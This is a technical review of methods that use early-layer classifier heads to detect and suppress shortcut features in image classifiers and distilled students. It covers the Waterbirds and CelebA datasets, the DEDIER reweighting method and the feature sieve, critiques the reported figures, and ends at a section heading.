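# Early-layer readouts that reveal and suppress shortcut features in image classifiers

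## Shortcut features and classifier heads on inner layers

A shortcut feature, often called a spurious feature, is a property of an input that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Image classifiers often depend on such features. For example, a neural network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds can get most of its training pictures right by checking for water behind the bird, but it then misclassifies a duck in a forest.

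Two projects from Google Research India, one of them with IIT Bombay and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, looked for shortcuts in a network by attaching a small extra classifier to its early layers. *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (Tiwari, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) used that classifier's confident mistakes to decide which examples to weight more heavily when training a small network to imitate a large one. *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2023) trained the network to remove whatever information the extra classifier could use.

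The bird example comes from Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans, lakes and forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds got a water background and 95% of the landbirds got a land background. The background is the shortcut, and the bird is the core feature because it predicts the label even when the shortcut fails. A gull over the sea is an aligned example because the shortcut points to its true label, while a gull in a bamboo forest is a conflicting example because the shortcut points to the wrong one. Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, count an example as aligned if a rule that uses only the shortcut would classify it correctly.

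Standard training makes no correction for any of this. It looks for the network weights $\theta$ that minimise the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on image $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Papers call it ERM, for empirical risk minimisation. On Waterbirds, a rule based on the background alone is already right for 95% of the training images, so the average leaves little to gain from learning about birds.

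Average accuracy hides the damage for the same reason. Researchers therefore split the test images into groups, one for each combination of label and shortcut, and report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds with standard training. It reached 97.3% on average, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, and 60.0% on the worst group. A rule that used only the background would score zero on the groups where background and label conflict, so this network had also learned something about the birds.

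### Heads that read an inner layer

In both projects, most image experiments used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50. After an initial convolution and a pooling step, the image passes through eight residual blocks, grouped into four stages of two. Each block has two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position, and adds its input to their output. Each stage after the first halves the height and width of the grid of positions and doubles the number of values at each position, from 64 in the first stage to 512 in the last. The network then averages each value over all positions, and one linear layer turns the 512 averages into class scores.

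Depth also sets how much of the image a single position can depend on. In an image 224 pixels wide, a position at the end of the first stage depends on a patch 43 pixels across. The patch grows to 99 pixels by the end of the second stage and 211 by the end of the third. The smallest patch is large enough for ripples on water but often too small for the outline of a whole bird.

An auxiliary head is a small extra classifier $a$ attached to an inner layer. It takes the network's output after some block $d$, written $g_d(x)$, and learns to predict the same labels as the full network. Its class probabilities, $a(g_d(x))$, are the early readout. The remaining blocks also receive $g_d(x)$ and compute the normal output, unaffected by the head. Tiwari and colleagues considered three attachment points on ResNet-18, at the ends of the first three stages (after blocks 2, 4 and 6).

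Heads differ in how much computation they do. A linear head only computes weighted sums of the layer's values. A head with its own convolutional block first computes new features from those values, so a one-block head after block 2 has about as much computation behind its prediction as block 3 has behind its output. If such a head predicts the label correctly, this may be partly due to the features it computed itself. Tiwari and colleagues used linear heads for the measurements that motivate their method and a one-block head in the method itself. Tiwari and Shenoy's heads also consist of residual blocks, in varying numbers.

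Classifier heads on inner layers also differ in whether they change the features they measure. Networks learn by passing an error signal, the gradient, backwards from the output through the layers. If the gradient of the head's error flows into the blocks below, those blocks change to make the label easier to read at that point, and the head then measures features it helped to create. Tiwari and Shenoy stop the gradient at the head while it learns, so it can use only features the network already had. In their forgetting steps, they instead freeze the head and send a gradient through it to change the early blocks.

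A related tool predicts a named feature, such as the background, instead of the label. Researchers freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on one layer to predict the feature, and test it on new images. The classifier's accuracy is the feature's decodability at that layer. High decodability shows that the layer contains the information in an easily usable form, but not that the network uses it.

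Distillation, the setting of the reweighting method, trains a small student network to match the outputs of a larger teacher. The usual loss for one example is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{teacher}},$$

where the first term is the student's error on the true label, the second is the distance between the student's class probabilities and the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets the mix. The appeal is that the student learns from the teacher's graded probabilities as well as from bare labels. The trouble, as Tiwari and colleagues sum up earlier work, is that small students tend to lean on shortcuts more than their teachers do, even when they nearly match them on average accuracy.

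### The datasets

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Conflicting share of training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 5.0% (240 of 4,795) |
| CelebA hair colour | blond or not blond | gender | 0.85% (1,387 blond men of 162,770 faces) |
| CIFAR-MNIST | automobile with a 0, or truck with a 1 | the digit | 0% |
| BAR | six human actions | place | 0% |
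| NICO, animal part | ten animals | context | 0%, in the sense of unseen contexts |
| ImageNet-9 | nine broad classes | texture or background | 0%, by convention |
| ImageNet-A | classes from ImageNet | texture, colour, background | none: test images only |

*Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the full group counts for the top two rows, and they match the totals and smallest groups that Sagawa and colleagues give. The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The appendix of Tiwari and colleagues instead lists waterbirds on water as the largest group, at 72.7%. Its table appears to swap both the bird names and the background names, which does not change which groups are aligned and which are conflicting.

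CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, is less clear-cut. Its training set has 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Tiwari and Shenoy count only the blond men as conflicting with the shortcut, which makes sense because gender is a strong clue to hair color only for men. About 98% of the men are not blond, while only a quarter of the women are blond. Under the rule "women are blond, men are not", non-blond women would conflict too, and the share of conflicting images would rise to 45%, but that rule would be less accurate than always answering "not blond". Tiwari and Shenoy also say that women make up more than 99% of the blond training images, but the counts give 94%, as *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) also reports. *Intervening on early readouts for mitigating spurious features and simplicity bias* (Tiwari and Shenoy, 2024), which later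 summarized both projects, names non-blond women as the group on which models typically do worst. In the accuracies that Tiwari and colleagues measured, the teacher and all three students did worst on blond men.

Five of the seven rows have no conflicting training examples, so a good score on them can't be credited to the training data alone. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made CIFAR-MNIST by stacking a handwritten digit and a small photograph into one image. Either half predicts the label perfectly, so the digit is a shortcut only because the experimenter scrambles it at test time. BAR has the same ambiguity in real photographs. Nam and colleagues filled its 1,941 training images with typical pairs of action and place, such as climbing on a rock wall or vaulting against the sky, and kept 654 images that break the pairing for the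 test. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) points out that the same training data could just as well be used for recognising places. A network's preference for the action must therefore come from pretraining, from the images used to tune the method, or from a preference built into the method. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* avoids the problem by moving 5% of the test images into training.

For the remaining datasets, the zero partly reflects how "conflicting" images are defined. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (2019) introduced NICO, which sorts images by context so that training and test data can differ in a controlled way. Its animal part has 12,980 images in ten contexts per class, but a context may be an activity or an attribute, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found that few of the contexts are distinct environments. Tiwari and Shenoy train on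 seven contexts per animal and test on all ten. A "conflicting" image here is one in an unfamiliar context, which doesn't necessarily suggest a wrong animal.

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped ImageNet photographs into the nine classes of ImageNet-9 to study backgrounds. Networks trained only on backgrounds still classified 40 to 50% of test images correctly, while guessing would get 11%. The paper also reports a few ordinary test images whose backgrounds mislead a network, so the training set presumably contains some conflicting images that nobody has marked as such. Tiwari and Shenoy treat texture as the shortcut in this dataset and use ImageNet-A as the conflicting test set. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected its 7,500 images by discarding every candidate that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. Some of the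 failures they describe come from texture and colour, but others come from backgrounds or from classes that the network applies too broadly, such as calling a bicycle a tricycle. Higher accuracy on ImageNet-A therefore shows that a network handles hard images better, but it is only weak evidence that the network relies less on texture.

### The assumption behind both methods

Tiwari and Shenoy explicitly assume that simple features are learned quickly, are available in the layers near the input, and spread from there through the rest of the network, where they keep complex features from developing. These assumptions build on simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. The reweighting project makes the same assumptions. Tiwari and Shenoy also warn that the real relations are "substantially more nuanced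 than a simple one-to-one correspondence".

The warning is needed because the assumption combines three claims that could be true or false independently: that shortcuts sit early in the network, that they take little computation, and that they crowd out other features. Tiwari and Shenoy say that simple features are early "by definition". If simple just means early, finding simple features in early layers is not a discovery, so simplicity must first be measured in some other way.

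The most striking evidence for crowding out comes from Shah and colleagues, who measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes with it. They trained networks on data with several features, then shuffled either the simplest feature or all the complex ones together between test examples to see which the networks used. The networks used only the simplest feature, even with 249 complex ones alongside it. In another experiment, the simple feature could support only 95% accuracy, while each complex one could support 100%. The networks reached about 95% and ignored the complex features, although they learned them perfectly well once the simple one was removed. On CIFAR-MNIST, four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit.

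These results don't show where in a network shortcut features appear. Shah and colleagues proved their theorem for networks with a single hidden layer, which have no "early" or "late" layers to compare. They only hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple in their sense. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature, while the features in a stacked image are at least clear.

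*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) is the main source on how easily networks compute different features. It used images with controlled shape, texture and colour, and measured how well each feature could be decoded from untrained networks. Colour was the easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks relied more on the one that had been easier to decode. A feature that can be read from random weights takes almost no computation to extract, so decodability before training is a decent independent measure of how easy a feature is to compute. In a separate test, a small network trained on binary inputs relied more on an easy feature that predicted the label 80% of the time than on a harder one that predicted it 90% of the time.

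Evidence on learning speed supports the same conclusion. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, with 99% of the examples aligned. When the label was the digit and colour was the shortcut, accuracy on balanced test data was 50%, compared with 96% after training on unbiased data. When the label was colour and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy stayed at nearly 100%. Conflicting examples were equally rare in both cases, so their rarity cannot explain the difference, and colour must be easier to learn. When colour was the shortcut, the loss on aligned examples also fell first. However, this shows only what the network learns early in training, not which features its early layers represent.

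The claim about location has the least support in this older work. Tiwari and Shenoy cite Hermann and Lampinen for it, but Hermann and Lampinen decoded features only from the last convolutional layers onwards and did not compare these with early layers. One of their results is also in some tension with the claim. A ten-by-ten-pixel patch was enough to identify their textures, which should suit early layers, yet the networks favoured texture least.

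The two methods rely on different parts of the assumption. Reweighting requires a shallow head to make its mistakes mainly on conflicting examples, which should happen if the shortcut is easier to read in early layers than the core feature. It can work even if the shortcut doesn't crowd out other features. The feature sieve requires both the difference in readability and the crowding out. If the core feature is just as readable in the early layers, forgetting will erase it along with the shortcut, and if the shortcut isn't crowding out other features, erasing it won't make room for them.

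## What shallow heads get wrong, and how confidently

Before using early readouts for reweighting, Tiwari and colleagues checked whether shallow heads misclassify conflicting examples. They trained one ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and another on CelebA, each for one epoch, then fitted a linear head to the output of every layer. For each head, they recorded the share of conflicting examples it misclassified. They also recorded the confidence of its wrong answers, separately for conflicting examples and for all others.

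On Waterbirds, heads on the early layers misclassified nearly 100% of the conflicting examples. The head on the last layer misclassified far fewer, even after little training. CelebA showed the same pattern. All the heads were linear, so the drop mostly reflects a difference between the layers, not the heads.

### The confidence margin

To measure confidence, Tiwari and colleagues take the head's class probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ and subtract the second largest from the largest:

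$$\mathrm{cm}(\mathbf{p}) = p_{\max} - \max_{k \neq k_{\max}} p_k,$$

where $k_{\max}$ is the class with the largest probability. Suppose a head classifies two photographs of ducks in a forest, whose true label is waterbird. For one it gives landbird 0.95 and waterbird 0.05, a margin of 0.90. For the other it gives landbird 0.55 and waterbird 0.45, a margin of 0.10. Both answers are wrong, but only the 0.95 is confidently wrong. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a correct readout of 0.95 for waterbird would also have a margin of 0.90. A large margin is a warning sign only when the label shows that the answer was wrong.

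With two classes, as in Waterbirds and CelebA, the margin of an error determines its cross-entropy loss. A wrong answer with margin $m$ leaves a probability of $(1-m)/2$ for the true label, so its loss is $-\ln\frac{1-m}{2}$, which is 3.0 for the confident error above and 0.8 for the hesitant one. Ranking errors by margin therefore gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The two rankings can differ only with three or more classes.

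Tiwari and colleagues found that errors on conflicting examples had a clearly larger average margin than other errors. The gap was widest in the early layers.

*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) lists how often each label occurs with each shortcut. In the Waterbirds training set, 98.4% of the images with a land background show landbirds, and 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. A head that used only the background, and whose probabilities matched these frequencies, would misclassify every waterbird on land with a margin of 0.97 and every landbird on water with a margin of 0.70. It would get all the aligned examples right.

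The same calculation gives a different result on CelebA, where most women and most men are not blond. A head that used only gender would answer "not blond" for everyone, so it would misclassify both blond women and blond men. Its errors alone would not distinguish these two groups, but its confidence margin would, at 0.52 for the women and 0.96 for the men.

### How many of the errors are conflicting examples

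The near-100% figure is recall, the share of the conflicting examples that are among the head's errors. Recall means little without precision, the share of the errors that are conflicting examples. A head that always predicted "landbird" would have 100% recall on the 56 waterbirds on land in the training set without using the background. Its precision would be only 5%, because it would also misclassify the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

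Tiwari and colleagues report a precision of roughly 10 to 20% when they identify the worst group from errors alone, and they add the confidence margin to compensate. How bad that precision is depends on which examples they counted, because they use "worst group" and "minority group" interchangeably. If they counted only waterbirds on land, it is not far below the 23% that a head relying purely on the background would reach, since that head's errors would also include the 184 landbirds on water.

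If the 10 to 20% figure covered both conflicting groups, it would be poor, because a head that used only the background would reach 100%. With near-perfect recall, it would also imply 1,200 to 2,400 errors on the 4,795 training images, while always answering "landbird" would make only 1,113 errors. A trained head should not do worse than that, so the figure probably refers to waterbirds on land alone.

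Some errors are not caused by shortcuts. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) points out that when labels are noisy or images are corrupted, the examples a network misclassifies may not belong to minority groups. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains some wrong labels.

### Errors at the final layer

An alternative is to use the network's final output. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo et al., 2021) trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way but stopped early, after 60 epochs on Waterbirds and one on CelebA. It then trained a new network, repeating each training image the first had misclassified 100 times on Waterbirds and 50 times on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA.

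The early-stopped network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (recall), and these birds made up 19.1% of its errors (precision). For blond men in CelebA, recall was 94.7% and precision was 9.4%. Tiwari and colleagues report about the same precision for early readouts, so they seem to improve recall rather than precision. The comparison is loose because the networks differ in size and in how long they trained.

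Liu and colleagues also report how over-represented each group is among the errors. Their figures imply that the Waterbirds error set contains about 257 images: 49 waterbirds on land, 68 landbirds on water, 136 waterbirds on water and 4 landbirds on land. More than half are aligned, meaning that the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suspect this is because waterbirds make up only 23% of the training images, so the network gets them wrong more often on any background.

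These apparent false alarms were useful. When Liu and colleagues removed the waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. When they instead swapped every image in the set for a random one from the same group, it was 86.0%. Accuracy thus depended on the mix of groups and hardly at all on which images represented them. Low precision is therefore less of a problem for reweighting than it sounds, at least when the extra images come from a rare class.

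The method's weakness is its sensitivity to how long the first network trains. If that network trains for too long, it fits nearly all its training images and leaves few errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the final accuracy was high when the first network stopped between 40 and 60 epochs, and lower outside that range. Liu and colleagues chose the stopping point and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5%.

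*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) avoids the timing problem by starting from a fully trained network. Kumar blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. The idea is that the network classifies aligned examples by a shared rule but has memorised the conflicting ones individually, so blurring is more likely to change its predictions on those. The table compares the three signals on Waterbirds, with some values calculated from the published group figures.

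| Signal | Images flagged | Waterbirds on land: recall / precision | Both conflicting groups: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-layer errors after one epoch (Tiwari and colleagues) | not reported | near 100% / 10–20%, probably for this group | not reported separately |
| Final-layer errors, early-stopped network (Liu and colleagues) | about 257 | 87.5% / 19.1% | about 49% / 46% |
| Change under blur, fully trained network (Kumar) | 462 | 69.6% / 8.4% | 70.4% / 36.6% |

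Kumar's figures come from a single run on one dataset, so small differences in the table aren't meaningful. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because final-layer errors catch most of the waterbirds on land but only about 37% of the landbirds on water. A method can therefore look good on the worst group and still miss most of another conflicting group.

### A separate small network

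If a shallow head works because it can't compute much, a small network trained on its own should work too. In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, they added an artificial shortcut to 30% of the training images. The shortcut was a short red or blue line in the corner in one version and a faint noise pattern across the whole image in another. Their small network had one convolutional layer with four channels, followed by a linear classifier.

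After training the small network, they gave each image $x$ with label $y$ the weight

$$w = 1 - p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the small network assigns to the correct label. They then trained a much larger network with these weights. Images that the small network classified correctly and confidently counted for very little. This is the mirror image of reweighting by early errors. Dagaev and colleagues look for confident right answers and turn those images down, while Tiwari and colleagues look for confident wrong answers and turn those images up.

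Dagaev and colleagues tested how well the weights identified the shortcut images by training a simple classifier on the weights alone. Its accuracy was 91.5% when the shortcut was a coloured line and 90.4% when it was a noise pattern. With weights from a full-size ResNet-56, accuracy was 70.0% in both cases, no better than always answering "no shortcut", since 70% of the images had none. The large network's weights were practically useless for this purpose, presumably because it had learned to classify images both with and without the shortcut.

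Dagaev and colleagues gave each of the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet its own artistic style. A one-layer network reached 70.1% accuracy on the stylised images, but only 8.5% when they trained and tested it on the ordinary ones. This is good evidence that some shortcuts take very little computation. It doesn't show where a deep network represents them, because the small network learns its own features.

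A small network can also learn more than the shortcut. Dagaev and colleagues found that their method helped less on pairs of classes that were easy to tell apart, such as frogs and ships. They suggest that the small network had learned something about the objects themselves, so the weights also suppressed useful images. A shallow head on an inner layer runs the same risk whenever the core feature is easy to read from that layer.

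### Reading from inside the model

Lee and Lee (2023) had already used errors to correct distillation in *Debiased Distillation by Transplanting the Last Layer*. They train a separate network with the student's architecture, find the images it misclassifies, and multiply the weight of those images by a fixed factor while the student learns to match the teacher's features. Their method still requires the extra network, and its list of errors stays the same as the student changes.

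An early readout comes from the student itself, so it reflects the features the student has at that moment. Refitting the head takes so little compute that it can be repeated throughout training. The margin also allows a graded weight for each error instead of a fixed factor.

Updating the error set more often does not always help. Liu and colleagues tried refreshing theirs with the final-layer errors of the network they were correcting. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with a refresh every 50 epochs, but 72.1% with one every 20 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. They could not explain why a fixed set works better. One plausible reason is that the final layer stops making the errors that reveal the shortcut once the correction takes effect.

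Early readouts have the advantage of not depending on catching the right training epoch, because a head with little capacity can keep making the same mistakes after the full network has stopped making them. When Tiwari and colleagues followed early readouts through a whole distillation run on Waterbirds, the conflicting groups always had the highest error rates at the early head, though the margins on those errors gradually shrank. The method does depend on choosing the right layer, and Tiwari and colleagues still used group labels on the validation images to choose it.

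### Confidently wrong and settled early

The diagnostic supports only the claim that, after one epoch, linear heads on early layers misclassify nearly all conflicting examples, and do so with larger margins than on their other errors. Tiwari and Shenoy later made the broader claim that early predictions are more often and more confidently wrong when the network relies on spurious features. This claim is about how networks that rely on a shortcut differ from networks that don't, whereas the diagnostic compared groups of examples within one network. Testing it directly requires a second network trained without the shortcut. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) uses such a pair, two ResNet-18s trained on chest X-rays with and without artificial shortcuts, to compare the confidence of heads layer by layer.

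The diagnostic also examined the network very early in its training. In *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023) proved that aligned and conflicting examples become separable in the first training steps of a two-layer network. Their proof concerns the network's final output, where the shortcut's influence grows with its strength and with how much more often it appears in one class than in the other. Groups can therefore become separable early in training without an early-layer readout. The diagnostic's evidence that depth matters is the contrast between layers of the same network at the same moment.

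The diagnostic also does not show that the network's predictions for aligned examples become final in early layers. If they did, the early head would classify these examples correctly and later layers would leave the predictions unchanged. Errors on conflicting examples do not establish either condition, and a correct early prediction on an aligned example could still change in later layers before changing back. Testing this requires tracking each example's prediction from layer to layer, as measurements of prediction depth do.

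## Using early errors to reweight distillation

Tiwari and colleagues built a training method on this diagnostic, DEDIER (Debiased Distillation using Early Readouts). The student learns to match a teacher, as in ordinary distillation, but examples that an early head misclassifies get more weight.

The method splits the student at a chosen depth $d$ into its early blocks, $g_d$, and all the later ones, and attaches an auxiliary head to the output of $g_d$. Every training example starts with a weight of 1. Each epoch then has four steps:

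1. The student trains on the whole dataset, with each example's teacher-matching loss multiplied by that example's current weight.
2. The head trains for one epoch on the same examples, using the true labels and ordinary cross-entropy.
3. The head predicts a label for every training example.
4. Those predictions set the weights for the next epoch.

All the weights are still 1 during the first epoch, so DEDIER begins as plain distillation. The student's loss over the training set is

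$$\sum_{i}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{label}}(x_i) + \lambda\, w_i\, L_{\text{teacher}}(x_i)\Big],$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of example $i$. Tiwari and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, which removes the first term, so the student never trains on the labels directly. The labels only train the head and decide which of its answers count as errors.

This should make the method fairly tolerant of wrong labels. If a photograph of a landbird is labelled "waterbird" and the head predicts "landbird", the photograph gets a large weight, but the student still learns from the teacher's output, not the wrong label. This protection fails if the teacher has memorised the wrong label.

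### The weight rule

For an example with true label $y$, head prediction $\hat{y}$ and confidence margin $m$, the weight is

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y,\\ e^{\beta m^{\alpha}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The setting $\beta$ fixes the largest possible weight, $e^{\beta}$, which an error gets at a margin of 1. The setting $\alpha$ controls how much a smaller margin reduces the weight. When $\alpha$ is close to zero, $m^{\alpha}$ is close to 1 for almost any margin, so all errors get nearly the same weight.

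Tiwari and colleagues tuned these settings separately for Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic group. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the shortcut is negation. Lee and Lee report that 76% of pairs with a word like "never" are contradictions, compared with 30% of the rest. The table shows the chosen settings and the weights they give to an error at three margins.

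| Dataset | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Head position (1 = earliest of 3) | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.5 | Margin 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 35 | 48 | 53 |
| CelebA | 0.1 | 3.5 | 1 | 16 | 26 | 32 |
| CivilComments | 0.05 | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 | 20 |
| MultiNLI | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 19 |

On Waterbirds, an image's distillation weight depends far more on whether the head misclassifies it than on how confident the head is in the error. Suppose the head gives an image of a duck in a forest a probability of 0.51 for landbird and 0.49 for waterbird. The margin is only 0.02, but the image gets a weight of 27. If the probabilities were swapped, its weight would be 1. Confidence makes more difference on CelebA, where a misclassified example's weight doubles between margins of 0.1 and 0.9, and most on MultiNLI, where it nearly triples.

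In DeTT, Lee and Lee's method, the fixed factor for errors is 50, and DEDIER's graded weights on Waterbirds are mostly close to that.

### Where the added weight goes

On Waterbirds, Tiwari and colleagues report mean weights of 49.0 for the 56 waterbirds on land, 39.1 for the 184 landbirds on water, 10.6 for the 1,057 waterbirds on water and 3.2 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. (Their table swaps the bird and background names again, but the group sizes show which is which.) Conflicting examples make up 5% of the data but receive about 31% of the total weight, calculated by multiplying each mean by its group's size.

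The weights also shifted the balance between the two classes. Waterbirds on any background make up 23% of the images but got 43% of the weight. On CelebA, this shift was larger than the shift toward the conflicting group. Blond men went from 0.9% of the images to about 6% of the weight and blond women from 14% to 41%, so blond people had nearly half the weight in total. A head that relied only on gender would produce this pattern. (These figures use the dataset's count of 1,387 blond men; the table lists 138, apparently with a digit missing.)

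So DEDIER partly works as a class-balancing method. Tiwari and colleagues did not compare it with simply giving the two classes equal weight, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires a readout.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the head's precision. On Waterbirds, most errors get similar weights, so a group's total weight above the baseline of 1 per image is roughly proportional to its number of errors. On this basis, about 35% of the head's errors were conflicting examples and 10% were waterbirds on land. The 10% fits the 10 to 20% precision that Tiwari and colleagues report for the worst group, which supports the reading that they counted only waterbirds on land.

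### The teacher and the competing methods

The teacher was a ResNet-50 for images and BERT, a standard language model, for text. The students were ResNet-18 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Tiwari and colleagues trained the teacher with Group DRO, a method that Sagawa and colleagues developed for large networks. Where standard training minimises the average loss over all examples, Group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

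$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell(\theta; x_i, y_i),$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. This requires a group label for every training example.

It also requires strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit its training data. A large network can fit every training image, which leaves almost no loss to reduce even in the worst group. With ordinary settings, Sagawa and colleagues got 76.9% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. This rose to 84.6% when they made the penalty on large network weights 10,000 times stronger, and to 86.0% when they instead stopped training after one epoch.

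Two of the competing methods also use the teacher's last layer. SimKD copies that layer into the student, freezes it, and trains the rest of the student to reproduce the features the layer receives in the teacher. DeTT does the same but also applies the fixed weight to examples that a separate network misclassifies. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, with average accuracy in brackets.

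| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (Group DRO) | 91.4 (92.6) | 90.0 (92.7) | 76.7 (86.1) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| *Small network, no teacher* | | | | |
| Standard training | 33.8 (75.0) | 44.1 (95.9) | 57.5 (91.0) | 14.1 (50.7) |
| Just Train Twice | 80.5 (86.7) | 77.8 (86.4) | 60.0 (84.0) | 25.2 (55.1) |
| Group DRO | 81.1 (87.0) | 86.4 (93.0) | 77.3 (82.2) | 47.5 (50.7) |
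| *Small network, with teacher* | | | | |
| Plain distillation, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 67.9 (87.9) | 62.0 (95.6) | 69.1 (87.5) | 46.2 (57.5) |
| Plain distillation, $\lambda = 1$ | 84.9 (88.6) | 84.4 (93.7) | 74.0 (85.0) | 51.0 (57.3) |
| SimKD | 71.4 (82.1) | 89.0 (93.0) | 74.0 (87.0) | 64.1 (70.7) |
| DeTT | 87.5 (90.1) | 89.5 (92.8) | 75.0 (86.7) | 77.9 (78.9) |
| DEDIER | 89.8 (92.1) | 89.6 (93.2) | 78.3 (84.4) | 78.9 (80.1) |

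DEDIER has the best worst-group accuracy of any student on all four datasets, though on CelebA it leads DeTT by 0.1 points and its standard deviation across runs is 1.7 points. Tiwari and colleagues also say that it beats the other distillation methods on average accuracy on three of the four datasets, but their results support this only for Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Plain distillation has a higher average than DEDIER on CelebA, and DEDIER has the lowest average of the distilled students on CivilComments.

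On Waterbirds, DEDIER's weakest group was an aligned one, at 89.8%, while its two conflicting groups reached 90.6% and 92.1%. DeTT's weakest groups were the two conflicting ones, at 88.3% and 88.8%. A student that still relied heavily on the background would do worse on the conflicting groups, so these per-group results are better evidence that DEDIER reduced reliance on the shortcut than its worst-group accuracy alone.

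Nearly all of the competing methods' results match Lee and Lee's earlier table to the last digit, so comparing them with DEDIER's needs some care. Lee and Lee distilled from their own Group DRO teacher, which scored 90.8% on the worst Waterbirds group and 90.7% on CelebA's. Differences of less than a point between DEDIER and the other methods could therefore come from the teachers. The only clear mismatch is DeTT's worst-group score on MultiNLI, which Lee and Lee report as 70.2% and Tiwari and colleagues as 77.9%, with the same standard deviation. With the lower figure, DEDIER would lead by 8.7 points instead of 1.0.

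MultiNLI is also where the baselines look weakest. Plain distillation averaged only 57.3% on a task with three possible answers. *Improving Group Fairness in Knowledge Distillation via Laplace Approximation of Early Exits* (Fasth and Singh, 2025) reports an average of 83.5% for the same kind of student trained with a variant of DEDIER. Poorly trained baselines may explain much of the apparent improvement from 51.0% to 78.9% on the worst group.

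### How much the readout adds

Most of the improvement comes from the teacher. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is 56 points higher with DEDIER than with standard training, and plain distillation accounts for 51 of those points. On CelebA, plain distillation accounts for 40 of the 45.5 points gained.

Plain distillation does this well only when the student ignores the labels. With $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives the labels half the weight, worst-group accuracy drops by 17 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA. This is likely because the label term is the same as standard training, which rewards relying on the shortcut, while the debiased teacher's outputs depend on it much less.

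DEDIER's weights add about 5 points to plain distillation on each image dataset, but upweighting any reasonable list of errors might achieve some of this gain without an early readout. Lee and Lee ran the experiment closest to a control. They used plain distillation with $\lambda = 1$, without copying the teacher's last layer, and multiplied the weight of images that a separate, early-stopped network had misclassified. Worst-group accuracy was 86.3% on Waterbirds and 89.1% on CelebA.

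The early readout's remaining advantage is 3.5 points on Waterbirds and half a point on CelebA. The CelebA difference is well within the variation between runs. The Waterbirds difference is probably real, but the readout may not account for all of it. DEDIER's teacher was 0.6 points better on the worst group. Tiwari and colleagues also searched 60 combinations of weight settings and head positions, while Lee and Lee tried three values of their weighting factor.

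### Depth and confidence

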